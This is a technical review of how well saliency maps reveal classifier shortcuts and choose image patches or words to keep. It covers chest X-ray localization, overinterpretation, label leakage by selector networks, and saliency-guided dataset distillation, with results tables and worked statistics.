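The maps for the faulty models match the tag well, but the maps for the normal models match it nearly as well. For the dog images, the gradient map matches the tag better when the model ignores the tag than when it uses it. A map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the tag.

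Someone who doesn't know about the tag may see only ordinary images. On hand X-rays without tags, the maps for the faulty and normal models had an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 for the first three methods and 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps wouldn't alert a user to the fault. The maps from the first three methods did differ, since values below 0.4 count as weak similarity on their scale. But two sound models can also have quite different maps, as Ye and Farnia found, and a user normally has only one model to look at. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may still reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure for comparing different types of explanation.

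The 2022 study also included 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model. For the faulty model, the median recommendation was 4 without an explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad, whether or not the participants knew about possible shortcuts. The maps made people less willing to recommend the faulty model but didn't lead them to reject it. The median fell to 2 only when people knew what to look for and used TCAV, which measures how much a concept chosen by the user affects a prediction.

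### Medical images

Real X-rays have no planted answer, so researchers compare the map with a radiologist's marking. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) found that maps located abnormalities less accurately than radiologists did. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) found that several methods also failed tests of robustness and repeatability.

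Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) give the most recent figures in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from one American hospital, the NIH Clinical Center. They tested both models on X-rays from the same hospital, from Stanford (CheXpert) and from two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR). They counted a Grad-CAM map as a hit if its highest point fell inside the area radiologists had marked.

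| Share of hits | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, 191 findings | 0.487 | 0.188 | – |
| CheXpert, 827 findings | 0.541 | 0.368 | – |
| VinDr-CXR, 1,243 findings | 0.327 | 0.224 | – |
| CheXpert, 520 findings that other radiologists also located | 0.575 | 0.381 | 0.888 |

Results varied widely between conditions. For DenseNet-121, the hit rate was 0.964 for an enlarged heart in the NIH images but only 0.053 for thickening of the lung's lining in the Hanoi images. An enlarged heart is big and near the middle of the image, so even a map that always pointed to the centre would often hit it.

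A faithful map can miss the expected region if the model relies on a shortcut such as a hospital's tag. Classifiers do learn such shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip-fracture model that relied on the type of scanner. Kim and colleagues object that tests based on which regions people expect the model to use don't separate whether the explanation is correct from whether the model is. The hit rates therefore measure localization, which matters to a doctor who wants to know where the disease is, but they can't show whether a map is faithful.

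Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 is even an exact breakdown of the logit in one sense. The network averages each of its last feature maps $A^k$ over the $Z$ grid positions and adds the averages up with weights $w_k$ and a constant $b$, so

$$S_c = b + \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the Grad-CAM map, apart from its scale and the final ReLU. Every position has the same weight, so the error with the blind strip can't arise in this last step. But each grid position draws on a wide area of the image, so a high score over the heart may come from something elsewhere. Chapagai and colleagues add that a map made by rearranging the logit gives no independent evidence about whether the prediction is right.

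They tested this by trying to use the maps to spot false alarms, which made up 47 to 66 per cent of the positive findings, depending on the model and site. For each map, they divided the share of the total score that fell on the chest by the chest's share of the image. They calculated how often a correct finding scored higher than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. For DenseNet-121, the result was 0.484 at the NIH and 0.618 in Hanoi. The model's own confidence did better at both sites, with 0.646 and 0.685. Adding the map measure to a detector based on confidence never improved the result by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made DenseNet-121's detector worse.

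The measure is crude, because a map can lie entirely on the chest and still highlight the wrong part of it. More detailed measures might do better. But the result shows that a map can pass the randomization test and still be of little use for finding errors. When Chapagai and colleagues randomized the last layer, the rank correlation between the old and new maps was 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and −0.125 for the transformer.

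### Checking a suspected shortcut

Maps are most likely to help when the model relies on a single, visible object in one place and the user already suspects it. Adebayo and colleagues advise the user to choose images that contain the suspected shortcut and compute maps for the class associated with it. Since maps also highlight tags that a model ignores, the user should compare the maps with those from a model known not to use the tag. Zhou and colleagues recommend that developers first train a model that has to use a known feature and check whether their chosen method highlights it.

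Once the user suspects a specific feature, though, they can often test it more directly. They can paste the tag onto other images and count how many predictions change, which is how Adebayo and colleagues decided which models were faulty. The same kind of test works for a blurred background, which none of their maps reliably revealed.

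## Does a score tell us whether a region can be kept or discarded?

Before discarding part of an image, we need to know how the model's output changes when only the remaining patches are kept. The right selection also depends on who or what will use it, because patches that preserve one model's answer can be useless to another model or to a person.

### Scores rank patches, but selection chooses a set

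As in the Shapley formula, $v(S)$ is the output when only the patches in $S$ remain. An image with $d$ patches has $2^d$ possible sets, but a map has only $d$ scores. Those scores are enough to choose the best set of any size if every patch adds a fixed amount to the output whatever else is present, because the best set then consists of the highest-scoring patches. This no longer holds when patches duplicate each other or work together, as in the minimum and the product of two inputs.

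Suppose a dog logit rises by 6 if at least one ear is visible and by 2 if the collar is visible. The Shapley values are 3 for each ear and 2 for the collar. A program that keeps the two patches with the highest values keeps both ears and gains 6, although one ear and the collar would give 8.

When patches work together, there may be no ranking that picks the best patches for every number kept. Suppose a logit gains 4 if both halves of a word on a sign are visible, and 3 if a third patch is visible. The best single patch to keep is the third, but the best pair is the two halves of the word, since the third patch with either half gives only 3. No ranking gives both answers, because one that puts the third patch first also includes it in the top two.

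You, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure how badly a list of scores $\alpha_i$ describes the effect of keeping a set:

$$\text{error}(S) = \Big|\,v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_i\,\Big|$$

For the model $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$, with all three inputs at 1 and a baseline of zeros, suppose we score each input and predict the output for a subset by adding its inputs' scores. Whatever scores we choose, the errors over the eight subsets add up to at least 2. If we give a score of 1 to each of the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, and count a pair only when both its members are present, we get all eight outputs right. You et al. prove a lower limit on the total error for larger models of this kind, and find that it grows roughly exponentially with the number of inputs. Part of that growth comes from adding up errors over more subsets, since their number doubles with each input.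 They also prove that scores for suitable groups of inputs leave no error.

For a program that keeps the top $k$ parts, only one point on the insertion curve matters. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) gives the usual measure, where $f$ is the probability of the predicted class and a lower value is better:

$$\text{sufficiency}_k = f(x) - f(\text{top } k \text{ kept})$$

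You and colleagues tested this kind of selection on ImageNet-S, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They kept the 20 per cent of patches with the highest scores and gave the result to a vision transformer, which has an error rate of 9.7 per cent on whole images.

| Method | Error with top 20% kept | Insertion area | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 30.6% | 0.878 | 0.421 |
| LIME | 32.7% | 0.859 | 0.476 |
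| Grad-CAM | 45.5% | 0.817 | 0.416 |
| Integrated Gradients | 58.1% | 0.661 | 0.664 |
| RISE | 73.2% | 0.635 | 0.708 |

Grad-CAM and SHAP have almost the same deletion area, but keeping Grad-CAM's patches leads to 15 points more error than keeping SHAP's. The insertion area ranks all five methods correctly. The comparison includes no random selection, so it doesn't show how much any of the maps helped.

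The problem also arises outside images. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) argues that the features with the highest SHAP values may not explain a given prediction. On credit and spam data, the paper's own ranking, based on tests of sufficiency, gave more informative sets of features than SHAP did at the same size.

Changing the method or retraining the model can also change the selection. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, retraining with a new random seed can reverse the order of two interchangeable features half the time. Its solution is to average SHAP values over many retrained models, which gives such features a stable tie. The tie correctly describes their importance, but a program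 can't use it to decide which feature to keep and which to drop.

### This model, another model or a person

A selection of pixels may need to preserve the original model's output, the information another model needs, or the content a person needs. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, compared all three on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Starting with the whole image, they repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal reduced the model's confidence least. They kept the 5 per cent of pixels that had lasted longest, about 51 of 1,024, and set the rest to zero.

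| Who classifies the 5 per cent of pixels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The ResNet18 used to choose them | 94.8% |
| A second ResNet18, already trained on whole images | 25.8% |
| A ResNet20, already trained on whole images | 29.2% |
| A VGG16, already trained on whole images | 27.5% |
| New ResNet18s trained on such pixels | 95.0% |
| New ResNet20s trained on such pixels | 94.9% |
| New VGG16s trained on such pixels | 94.9% |
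| People | 19.2% |

The original ResNet18 was about as accurate on these pixels as on whole images, and slightly more confident. On a random 5 per cent of pixels, its accuracy fell to 10 per cent, the level expected from guessing. But a second network with the same architecture, trained on the same data from a different random start, misclassified about three quarters of the images when given the same selected pixels. Images compressed this way for one classifier could therefore become mostly useless when a newly trained version replaces it.

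The result for people comes from four participants and 100 images, with pixels chosen using all three types of network. People classify about 94 per cent of whole CIFAR-10 images correctly. Carter and colleagues suggest that the participants did better than guessing because of colours, such as the blue of the sky behind an aeroplane.

Carter and colleagues searched ImageNet images for small sets of pixels that kept an Inception v3's confidence at 90 per cent or more. These sets covered only 9 per cent of the image on average and often lay near its borders. In a photograph of a pizza, the pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and in one of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

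A search through so many possible sets might find one that happens to trigger the network, as a search for adversarial images does. Carter and colleagues reply that new networks trained on the selected pixels also classify new images well, so the pixels must contain real patterns that hold across the dataset. But the new networks may have learned something other than these patterns, because the old network processed the whole image before selecting which pixels to keep.

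### Questions without their meaning

The same thing happens with text. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed the word scored least important from a question, recomputed the scores, and repeated this for as long as the model gave the same answer. This reduced one question about a passage, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

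Feng and colleagues then gave people either the original or the reduced questions. For questions about passages, people's F1 score, which measures the overlap between their answers and the correct ones, fell from 80.6 to 31.7. For questions about images, their accuracy fell from 76.1 to 40.6 per cent. When people compared the reduced question about a passage with an equally short random selection of words from the original question, they preferred the reduced one only 54 per cent of the time. The questions had been reduced in a way that kept the model's answers the same, so checking those answers would not have revealed that anything was missing.

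One passage says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl. The question asked where the Broncos practised, and "Broncos" was removed first because it had the lowest score. Nobody could then tell which team the question was about, but the model remained confident. In another question, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after just one unimportant word was removed. A program that scores all the words once and discards the lowest half would miss such changes. Recomputing the scores after every removal catches them, but as the Broncos example shows, it preserves only what this model uses.

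Feng and colleagues link the problem to overconfidence, since nobody had trained the models to give low confidence on meaningless questions. After they fine-tuned the models to be less confident on reduced inputs, the average reduced question about a passage grew from 2.3 to 5.0 words, with no loss of accuracy on whole questions. Training can therefore bring the words a model needs to answer closer to those a person needs, but a five-word question may still leave out an essential word.

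### When the choice of region gives away the answer

Some systems train one network, the selector, to choose which parts of an input to keep, and a second network to predict the label from those parts. This can go wrong even in a simple case. Suppose every photograph shows a cat or a dog in the middle, with a strip of grass along each side. The selector processes the whole photograph and keeps only the left strip for a cat and the right strip for a dog. The second network never receives any part of the animal, but it can be right every time because it can infer the label from the position of the grass. A person shown only the grass, without knowing how the selector works, would be right half the time.

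Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that ordinary training rewards this behaviour. They assume that the image determines the label, that there are at least as many features as classes, and that training penalises each feature kept. They prove that, under these conditions, the best solution for two networks trained together keeps at most one feature per image. In their experiment on handwritten digits, one such method (L2X) kept a single pixel and reached 96.0 per cent accuracy.

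To expose the code, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate judge on images with random pixels hidden. Random masks carry no information about the label, so the judge has to learn from the pixel values. Given the same single pixels, the judge was 11.4 per cent accurate, close to guessing. They warn that ROAR can miss the code, because a model retrained on the selector's own masks can learn it.

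A similar gap appeared on chest X-rays that were either normal or showed an enlarged heart. L2X reached 75.0 per cent accuracy with its own second network and 54.0 per cent with the judge. Two radiologists ranked L2X's selections last on average among four methods. They nearly always ranked REAL-X's selections first. REAL-X's second network learns only from randomly masked images, as the judge does.

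Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. A selector encodes information about the label $y$ if, for some of the sets $S$ it keeps, knowing that it chose $S$ changes the probability of the label even when we already know the values $x_S$:

$$P(y \mid x_S,\ \text{selector chose } S) \neq P(y \mid x_S)$$

With the grass strips, the left side is 1 for the correct animal and the right side is 1/2.

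The definition also covers cases where the selected region does matter. In one of their examples, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are fair coin tosses. If $c = 1$, the label equals $a$ 90 per cent of the time, and if $c = 0$, it equals $b$ 90 per cent of the time. A selector that keeps $a$ when $c = 1$ and $b$ when $c = 0$ always keeps the relevant coin, but it leaves out $c$, which it used to choose. Someone who knows the selector's rule can infer $c$ from which coin was kept and predict the label with 90 per cent accuracy. Someone who sees only that $a = 1$ can reach just 70 per cent, because half the time the label doesn't depend on $a$.

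Puli and colleagues prove that ROAR gives this selector its best possible score, because the two remaining coins carry no information about the label. The judge trained on random masks scores it below the best selection when there is no size limit. But if the selector may keep only one input, the judge scores it higher than always keeping $c$, even though always keeping $c$ hides no information in the choice. In an image version, a patch's colour determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When REAL-X could keep only one of the four patches, it kept the relevant animal and left out the colour for every image. Puli and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for the extra information in the choice, and estimating that information requires training another model.

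This kind of leakage probably explains part of Carter and colleagues' retraining result. Their ResNet20s reached 92.5 per cent accuracy on whole images, but 94.9 per cent when trained and tested on the 5 per cent of pixels selected with a more accurate ResNet18. The whole images already contained those pixels, so the improvement must come from the ResNet18's selection. ResNet18s reached 95.2 per cent on whole images, but only 92.5 per cent on pixels selected with a ResNet20. The new networks seem to have learned to infer the selecting network's prediction from which pixels it kept.

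Ordinary saliency maps also leak information about the class, as Rong et al. found with masks on CIFAR-10. You et al. trained a network only on the positions of the top-scoring 20 per cent of patches in ImageNet-S images. For one gradient-based method, the network reached 13.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing.

Leakage is a problem even if the second network gives the right answers. The selector has already classified the whole image, so passing a few pixels to another network saves little. A network trained on selected pixels can also do poorly if it later sees unfiltered images. Carter and colleagues' ResNet20s trained on selected pixels classified only 21.0 per cent of whole images correctly, compared with 38.7 per cent for those trained on random pixels. ResNet18 showed a smaller difference in the same direction, while VGG16 did better with selected pixels. High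 accuracy on selected pixels therefore need not carry over to whole images. However, whole images are very unlike either training set, so these results are weak evidence about milder compression.

### What it costs to test removal directly

Running the model again, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, is often practical for single patches. A 14-by-14 grid has 196 patches, so measuring the effect of removing each one takes 197 forward passes, including one for the whole image. A gradient map takes one forward and one backward pass. For a million images, removing each patch in turn takes 197 million forward passes, or about 55 hours at 1,000 passes a second. That may be acceptable for a dataset that is compressed once and used many times, but it makes no sense for a program that drops patches to answer one question faster.

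Testing sets costs much more:

| Test on 196 patches | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Remove each patch alone | 197, including the whole image |
| Remove every possible pair | 19,110 |
| Remove the least important patch, recompute, and repeat | 19,306 |
| Try every possible set | about $10^{59}$ |

Even repeated removal is impractical when done one pixel at a time. Carter and colleagues estimate that one ImageNet photograph would require about 4 billion passes through the model. They instead used gradients to remove 100 pixels at a time, which took one to two minutes for a batch of 32 images.

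Testing a finished selection takes only one more pass through the model, so it is reasonable to propose a set of patches using a map that takes little compute, then test that set on the model. If the output falls too far, the program can keep more patches. If the output rises steadily as the program restores patches, about eight passes are enough to find the smallest adequate number in the map's order. This check protects against bad rankings, but the result applies only to this model and this fill.

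A stricter test is whether the prediction stays the same whatever values the missing parts take. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) notes that finding small sets of parts that pass this test is computationally intractable after training, and that the substituted values can create out-of-distribution inputs. It proposes training the network to output a small sufficient subset of the input along with its prediction. This changes the model, so it doesn't help someone who has to select inputs for an existing one.

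*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) describes a stricter form of sufficiency that takes less computation to verify in networks that add up separate terms, each depending on one feature or a small group. Ordinary sufficiency requires checking all the terms together, because the missing features must have the same values in every term. The stricter form limits the effect of each term separately, so the number of rounds of checks grows only linearly.

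The stricter test, which takes the worst case for each term separately, can reject sufficient sets. Suppose a prediction survives any loss below 1.5, and a missing feature $u$ between 0 and 1 lowers one term by $u$ and another by $1 - u$. The total loss is always 1, so the kept set is sufficient. But each term can lose as much as 1 on its own, so the test adds these to get a loss of 2, and the set fails. Every set that passes is sufficient, but the smallest one that passes may be larger than necessary.

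### A test to pass before discarding anything

Anyone who wants to use saliency to choose which parts of an input to keep should compare it with simpler methods that keep the same amount. The comparison should also count any extra time needed to compute the map.

| Selection at the same budget | What it means if this does as well as the map |
|---|---|
| Random patches, and random blocks of similar shape | The scores add nothing useful |
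| A crop from the centre | The map may only reflect where photographers place objects |
| Patches with the strongest edges | The selection doesn't need a trained model |
| Patches that differ most from one another | Avoiding duplicates is as useful as finding important patches |

For the last row, a simple program can start with one patch and repeatedly add the patch least like those already kept. This requires no scores and avoids keeping both ears when one would be enough. Random selection needs several repeats because a single draw may do well by chance.

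The user should test the selected images on the existing model or the people that will use them. If engineers will instead train a new model, they should train one on each selection and test it on the kind of images it will be used on. The program should also compute its maps for the predicted class, as Carter and colleagues did, because maps made for the true label can leak that label to the new model. Where leakage is possible, a judge trained on random masks is a useful extra check.

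The user should also keep the original images, at least in cheap storage, because the score can't restore a discarded region if someone needs it for a later model or a new question.

Suppose such a test on 1,000 images gives these results:

| | Random selection right | Random selection wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency selection right | 660 | 80 | 740 |
| Saliency selection wrong | 40 | 220 | 260 |
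| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

Saliency selection gets 74 per cent right and random selection 70 per cent, a gain of 4 percentage points. Only the 120 images on which the selections disagree tell us which is better. Let $b = 80$ be the number right only with saliency, $c = 40$ the number right only with random selection, and $n = 1{,}000$. The gain and its standard error are

$$\frac{b - c}{n} = 0.040, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{118.4}}{1{,}000} \approx 0.011$$

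The 95 per cent interval is the gain plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 1.9 to 6.1 points, so saliency very probably beats this random selection on images of this kind. If the user ignored the pairing and treated the two results as coming from different images, the interval would widen to about 0.1 to 7.9 points. Neither interval includes the variation between random draws or training runs, so the user still has to repeat the test. The gain over the centre crop or the edge detector could be smaller, or negative.

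An average gain can hide a loss for a rare group. If 50 of the 1,000 images show a rare disease, the model could classify 45 more of the other images correctly with saliency selection, but 5 fewer of the rare-disease images. The total gain would be 40 images, but accuracy for the rare group would fall by 10 percentage points.

Testing the 50 images separately is necessary, but it gives little evidence about which selection is better. With the same proportions as before, the model would be right on 4 images only with saliency selection and on 2 only with random selection. The gain is again 4 points, but the interval now runs from about −5.5 to 13.5. The approximation is rough with so few disagreements, but an exact test leads to the same conclusion. If the two selections were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 2 would occur about 69 per cent of the time.

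With six disagreements, all six would have to favour the same selection for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. If the true gain were 4 points and the selections disagreed as often as before, the user would need about 580 images from the rare group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. A user with fewer images would be safer leaving the group's images whole.

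## How well does saliency choose what to keep in training data?

Training data should suit selection by saliency map. Engineers can compress a dataset once and train many models on it, so they can use maps that are slow to compute. They can also test the selection by training a new model on what is left. Dataset distillation replaces a large training set with a much smaller one that trains a model nearly as well. Some methods create new images by adjusting pixels. Others cut pieces out of real photographs, and a saliency map can choose the pieces.

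### What a budget of images per class counts

Researchers usually specify the size of the small dataset in images per class. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, so 10 images per class is 10,000 images, less than 1 per cent of the total.

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Dataset Distillation as Data Compression* that this budget ignores the labels. Most recent methods use soft labels, which are the probabilities that a trained network (the teacher) gives to each class. With 1,000 classes, an ordinary label takes at most 11 bits, while a soft label at full precision takes 4,000 bytes. The teacher also typically labels a new random crop of each image in every pass through the data. Over the common 300 passes, one image's labels would take 1.2 megabytes, eight times as much as the uncompressed image. Bao and colleagues propose counting bits per class instead,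 including the labels and any network needed to decode the images.

Soft labels also account for most of the accuracy. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Decoupled Dataset Distillation*, trained a ResNet-18 on 10 randomly chosen photographs per ImageNet class. It reached 6.1 per cent accuracy with ordinary labels and 45.8 per cent with soft labels. When a method combines soft labels with clever cropping, the cropping may therefore contribute little to its success.

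### Random crops, stitched together

The best-known cropping method is RDED, introduced by Sun, Shi and colleagues (2023) in *On the Diversity and Realism of Distilled Dataset*. For each class, RDED picks 300 photographs at random and takes five random crops from each. The teacher classifies the crops, and RDED keeps the one from each photograph with the lowest loss, which is the one the teacher most confidently assigns to the right class. To make 10 images per class, it takes the 40 best of these crops, shrinks them to 112 by 112 pixels and stitches them together in fours. The teacher then provides soft labels for the stitched images, and a new network trains on them.

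RDED tests directly whether the teacher can recognize the class from a crop, instead of using a saliency map. This takes one forward pass per crop. A ResNet-18 trained on 10 RDED images per ImageNet class reached 42.0 per cent accuracy, twice the accuracy with the best earlier method that Sun and colleagues compared. A ResNet-18 trained on all of ImageNet reaches about 70 per cent.

*Label-Augmented Dataset Distillation* (2024) argues that RDED is closer to knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, because the teacher keeps labelling new crops during training. The random control supports this. Zhong and colleagues retrained networks on RDED's images and on randomly chosen whole photographs, using soft labels for both:

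| ResNet-18 accuracy in per cent | RDED | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 10 per class | 46.3 | 45.8 |
| ImageNet, 50 per class | 58.9 | 61.8 |
| ImageNette (ten easy classes), 50 per class | 86.8 | 88.5 |
| ImageWoof (ten dog breeds), 10 per class | 46.5 | 36.5 |
| ImageWoof, 50 per class | 72.0 | 69.3 |

Selection helped a lot for dog breeds, where a random photograph may not show what distinguishes one breed from another. On all of ImageNet it made almost no difference at 10 images per class and lowered accuracy at 50. Zhong and colleagues attribute RDED's decline at larger budgets to a lack of variety. Sun and colleagues had already found that accuracy fell when the program chose from many more than 300 photographs per class. They attributed the drop to repeated patterns in the selected crops.

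### Dropping patches and restoring context

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Quantization*, use a saliency map to discard parts of images. They first select a varied set of photographs, then drop the quarter of each photograph's patches with the lowest Grad-CAM scores. Before training, a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing patches, reconstructs the images. The control drops a random quarter of the patches:

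| CIFAR-10 images kept | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patches dropped | 41.5 | 69.2 | 77.1 | 83.6 | 90.2 | 93.2 |
| Lowest Grad-CAM patches dropped | 42.3 | 70.4 | 77.8 | 84.0 | 90.6 | 93.5 |

Grad-CAM did better than random selection every time, by 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. This is one of the few clean comparisons of a saliency map with random selection on training data, although the results have no margins of error. The gain may be small because the autoencoder can often restore a randomly dropped patch from its neighbours. By Bao and colleagues' measure, the autoencoder should also count towards the size of the compressed dataset.

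In *FocusDD*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) crop each photograph to the region that receives the most attention from a vision transformer. On ImageNet at 10 images per class, a ResNet-18 trained on these crops reached 45.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 42.6 per cent for random crops and 41.6 per cent for the lowest-attention crops. The differences are modest partly because the crops are large. Each side is 80 per cent as long as the photograph's, so any two crops of the same photograph share at least 56 per cent of their area, and even the lowest-attention crop will often contain much of the object.

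Key crops alone weren't the best choice. Hu and colleagues stitched four pieces into each image and varied how many were key crops and how many were shrunken whole photographs. They trained a MobileNet-V2, a small network designed for phones:

| Key crops | Whole photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 32.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 2 | 34.2% |
| 1 | 3 | 33.2% |
| 0 | 4 | 31.8% |

Replacing one crop with a whole photograph raised accuracy by 2 points, probably because the network also learns from the surroundings that the crops leave out. Accuracy was only 0.8 points higher with four key crops than with four whole photographs. Even that difference can't be attributed to cropping alone, because the program took its crops from the highest-scoring photographs and chose the whole ones at random from the rest.

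### Shapley values instead of random crops

The most detailed test of saliency for this purpose is InfoUtil, from Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation*. They define how informative a selected part of an image $x$ is by how little the teacher's output $f$ changes when only that part remains:

$$I = -\lVert f(s \circ x) - f(x) \rVert$$

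The mask $s$ is 1 for the pixels kept and 0 for the rest. Sufficiency measures how well the kept pixels preserve the output, but InfoUtil doesn't maximize it directly. It divides the photograph into a grid, usually 4 by 4, and estimates a Shapley value for each patch. It then averages the values over blocks of 2 by 2 patches and crops around the block with the highest average. Because that average combines separate patch scores, the chosen block may not be the one that best preserves the output.

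A direct search for the block with the highest $I$ would take only ten forward passes, one for the whole photograph and one for each of the nine blocks of 2 by 2 patches in a 4 by 4 grid. Exact Shapley values for the same grid would take 65,536 passes, so Wang and colleagues estimate them.

InfoUtil then keeps the crops for which the gradient of the loss with respect to the teacher's weights is largest. Wang and colleagues prove that removing an example can affect training at that moment by at most a constant times the size of this gradient. A small gradient therefore guarantees a small effect, but an example with a large gradient may also have little effect.

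This rule also tends to favour the opposite kind of crop from RDED, which keeps the crops that the teacher gets most clearly right. For the teacher's last layer, the size of the gradient is $\lVert p - y \rVert\,\lVert h \rVert$, where $p$ is the predicted probabilities, $y$ the true label and $h$ the features that enter the layer. For features of a given size, this gradient is largest when the teacher is confidently wrong.

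### How much the map adds

Wang and colleagues report these accuracies for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet at 10 images per class:

| How the program chose the crops | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 30.4% |
| Shapley values, in the comparison with Grad-CAM | 43.9% |
| Random crops, lowest loss (RDED) | 42.0% |
| Random crops, largest gradient | 43.5% |
| Shapley values, largest gradient | 44.2% |

In the reported results, Grad-CAM does 11.6 points worse than RDED's random crops and Shapley values do about 2 points better, but the settings differ. RDED's 42.0 per cent is the figure Sun and colleagues published. InfoUtil adds further random alterations to the training images. At 1 and 10 images per class, it also takes soft labels from a teacher trained for only ten passes through the data, because such a teacher's less certain labels help when there are few images. Zhong and colleagues raised RDED's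 result from 42.0 to 46.3 per cent by changing how the new network was trained, so a 2-point gap between different training procedures is weak evidence that Shapley values choose better crops.

InfoUtil's advantage over RDED on ImageWoof depends on the teacher. At 10 images per class, the advantage was 12.9 points in the main results, but only 5.1 points when both methods used a fully trained teacher. RDED's figures in the second comparison are again identical to the published ones, so other settings may still have differed.

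The result for Grad-CAM is also hard to interpret. The Shapley figures in that comparison don't match InfoUtil's main results (7.2 against 12.8 per cent at 1 image per class), which suggests that the settings differed. The gap between the two maps shrinks from 13.5 points at 10 images per class to 4.3 points at 50. The choice of map does seem to matter, but this is weak evidence that Grad-CAM is worse than choosing at random, especially since Grad-CAM beat random selection in *Dataset Quantization*.

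The last two rows of the table give the fairest estimate of what the map adds, because both versions keep the crops with the largest gradients and differ only in how they crop. Cropping with Shapley values adds 0.7 points on ImageNet at 10 images per class, 0.8 points on ImageWoof at 50 and 1.2 points on ImageNette at 50. InfoUtil's main results for these settings have margins of error of 0.4 to 0.8 points, so the gains are probably real but small.

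### Why the highest-scoring crop is a poor choice

InfoUtil adds random noise to the averaged Shapley values before it picks a crop. Removing the noise lowered accuracy in all twelve settings that Wang and colleagues tested, and usually by more when the budget was larger:

| | With noise | Without noise |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1 per class | 12.8% | 9.6% |
| ImageNet, 10 per class | 44.2% | 38.5% |
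| ImageNet, 50 per class | 58.0% | 48.3% |
| ImageNette, 50 per class | 86.2% | 70.6% |

Random crops with the same gradient scoring reached 43.5 per cent on ImageNet at 10 images per class and 85.0 per cent on ImageNette at 50. Always taking the highest-scoring crop was 5 and 14 points worse, respectively. The map helped only when the program added noise to its scores. The noise has twice the standard deviation of the scores, so the correlation between the noisy and original scores is only about $1/\sqrt{1 + 2^2} \approx 0.45$.

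A map scores each photograph separately, so its scores don't reflect whether the other selected crops already show the same thing. Suppose every photograph of a dog breed has two useful regions, the face and the body, and the face always scores higher. A program that takes the best crop from each of 200 photographs will select 200 faces, and a network trained on them will do poorly on a dog seen from behind. With InfoUtil's level of noise, the program would choose the body in about 24 per cent of the photographs, which gives roughly 152 faces and 48 bodies. Greedy selection loses more at larger budgets for the same reason, since another hundred faces add little after the first few.

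Duplicate crops may cause some of the loss. InfoUtil makes five crops of each photograph, four with noise and one without. Without noise, all five are the same. Unless the program removes duplicates, it may fill the budget with copies, which would lower accuracy even if the map's highest-scoring regions varied from one photograph to the next. Keeping one noise-free crop per photograph would separate the two explanations. In either case, adding noise is a cruder way to get variety than choosing crops that differ from one another.

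### Does one model's choice suit another?

A compressed dataset is most useful if it can train types of network other than the one used to select its contents. Wang and colleagues compare InfoUtil with RDED for several pairs of networks. When a ResNet-18 is used to select the crops and a MobileNet-V2 is trained on them, their table lists 37.1 per cent accuracy for InfoUtil and 40.4 per cent for RDED. This would suggest that the ResNet-18's saliency map is a worse way to choose crops for training another network than random cropping with a loss test.

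However, the RDED figures appear to be in the wrong places. In Sun and colleagues' table, the rows are the networks being trained and the columns are the networks that choose the crops. Wang and colleagues' table has these the other way round, but it repeats RDED's numbers without swapping them. With RDED's results in the right places, the comparison changes:

| Chooses the crops → learns from them | RDED, as Wang and colleagues list it | RDED, from the original table | InfoUtil |
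|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → MobileNet-V2 | 40.4 | 34.4 | 37.1 |
| MobileNet-V2 → ResNet-18 | 34.4 | 40.4 | 39.2 |
| VGG-11 → ResNet-18 | 22.7 | 36.6 | 35.1 |
| VGG-11 → MobileNet-V2 | 21.6 | 28.7 | 31.6 |

InfoUtil now does better than RDED when MobileNet-V2 learns from another network's choices, but slightly worse when ResNet-18 does. With VGG-11 and ResNet-18, InfoUtil appeared to lead by 12 points but now trails by 1.5.

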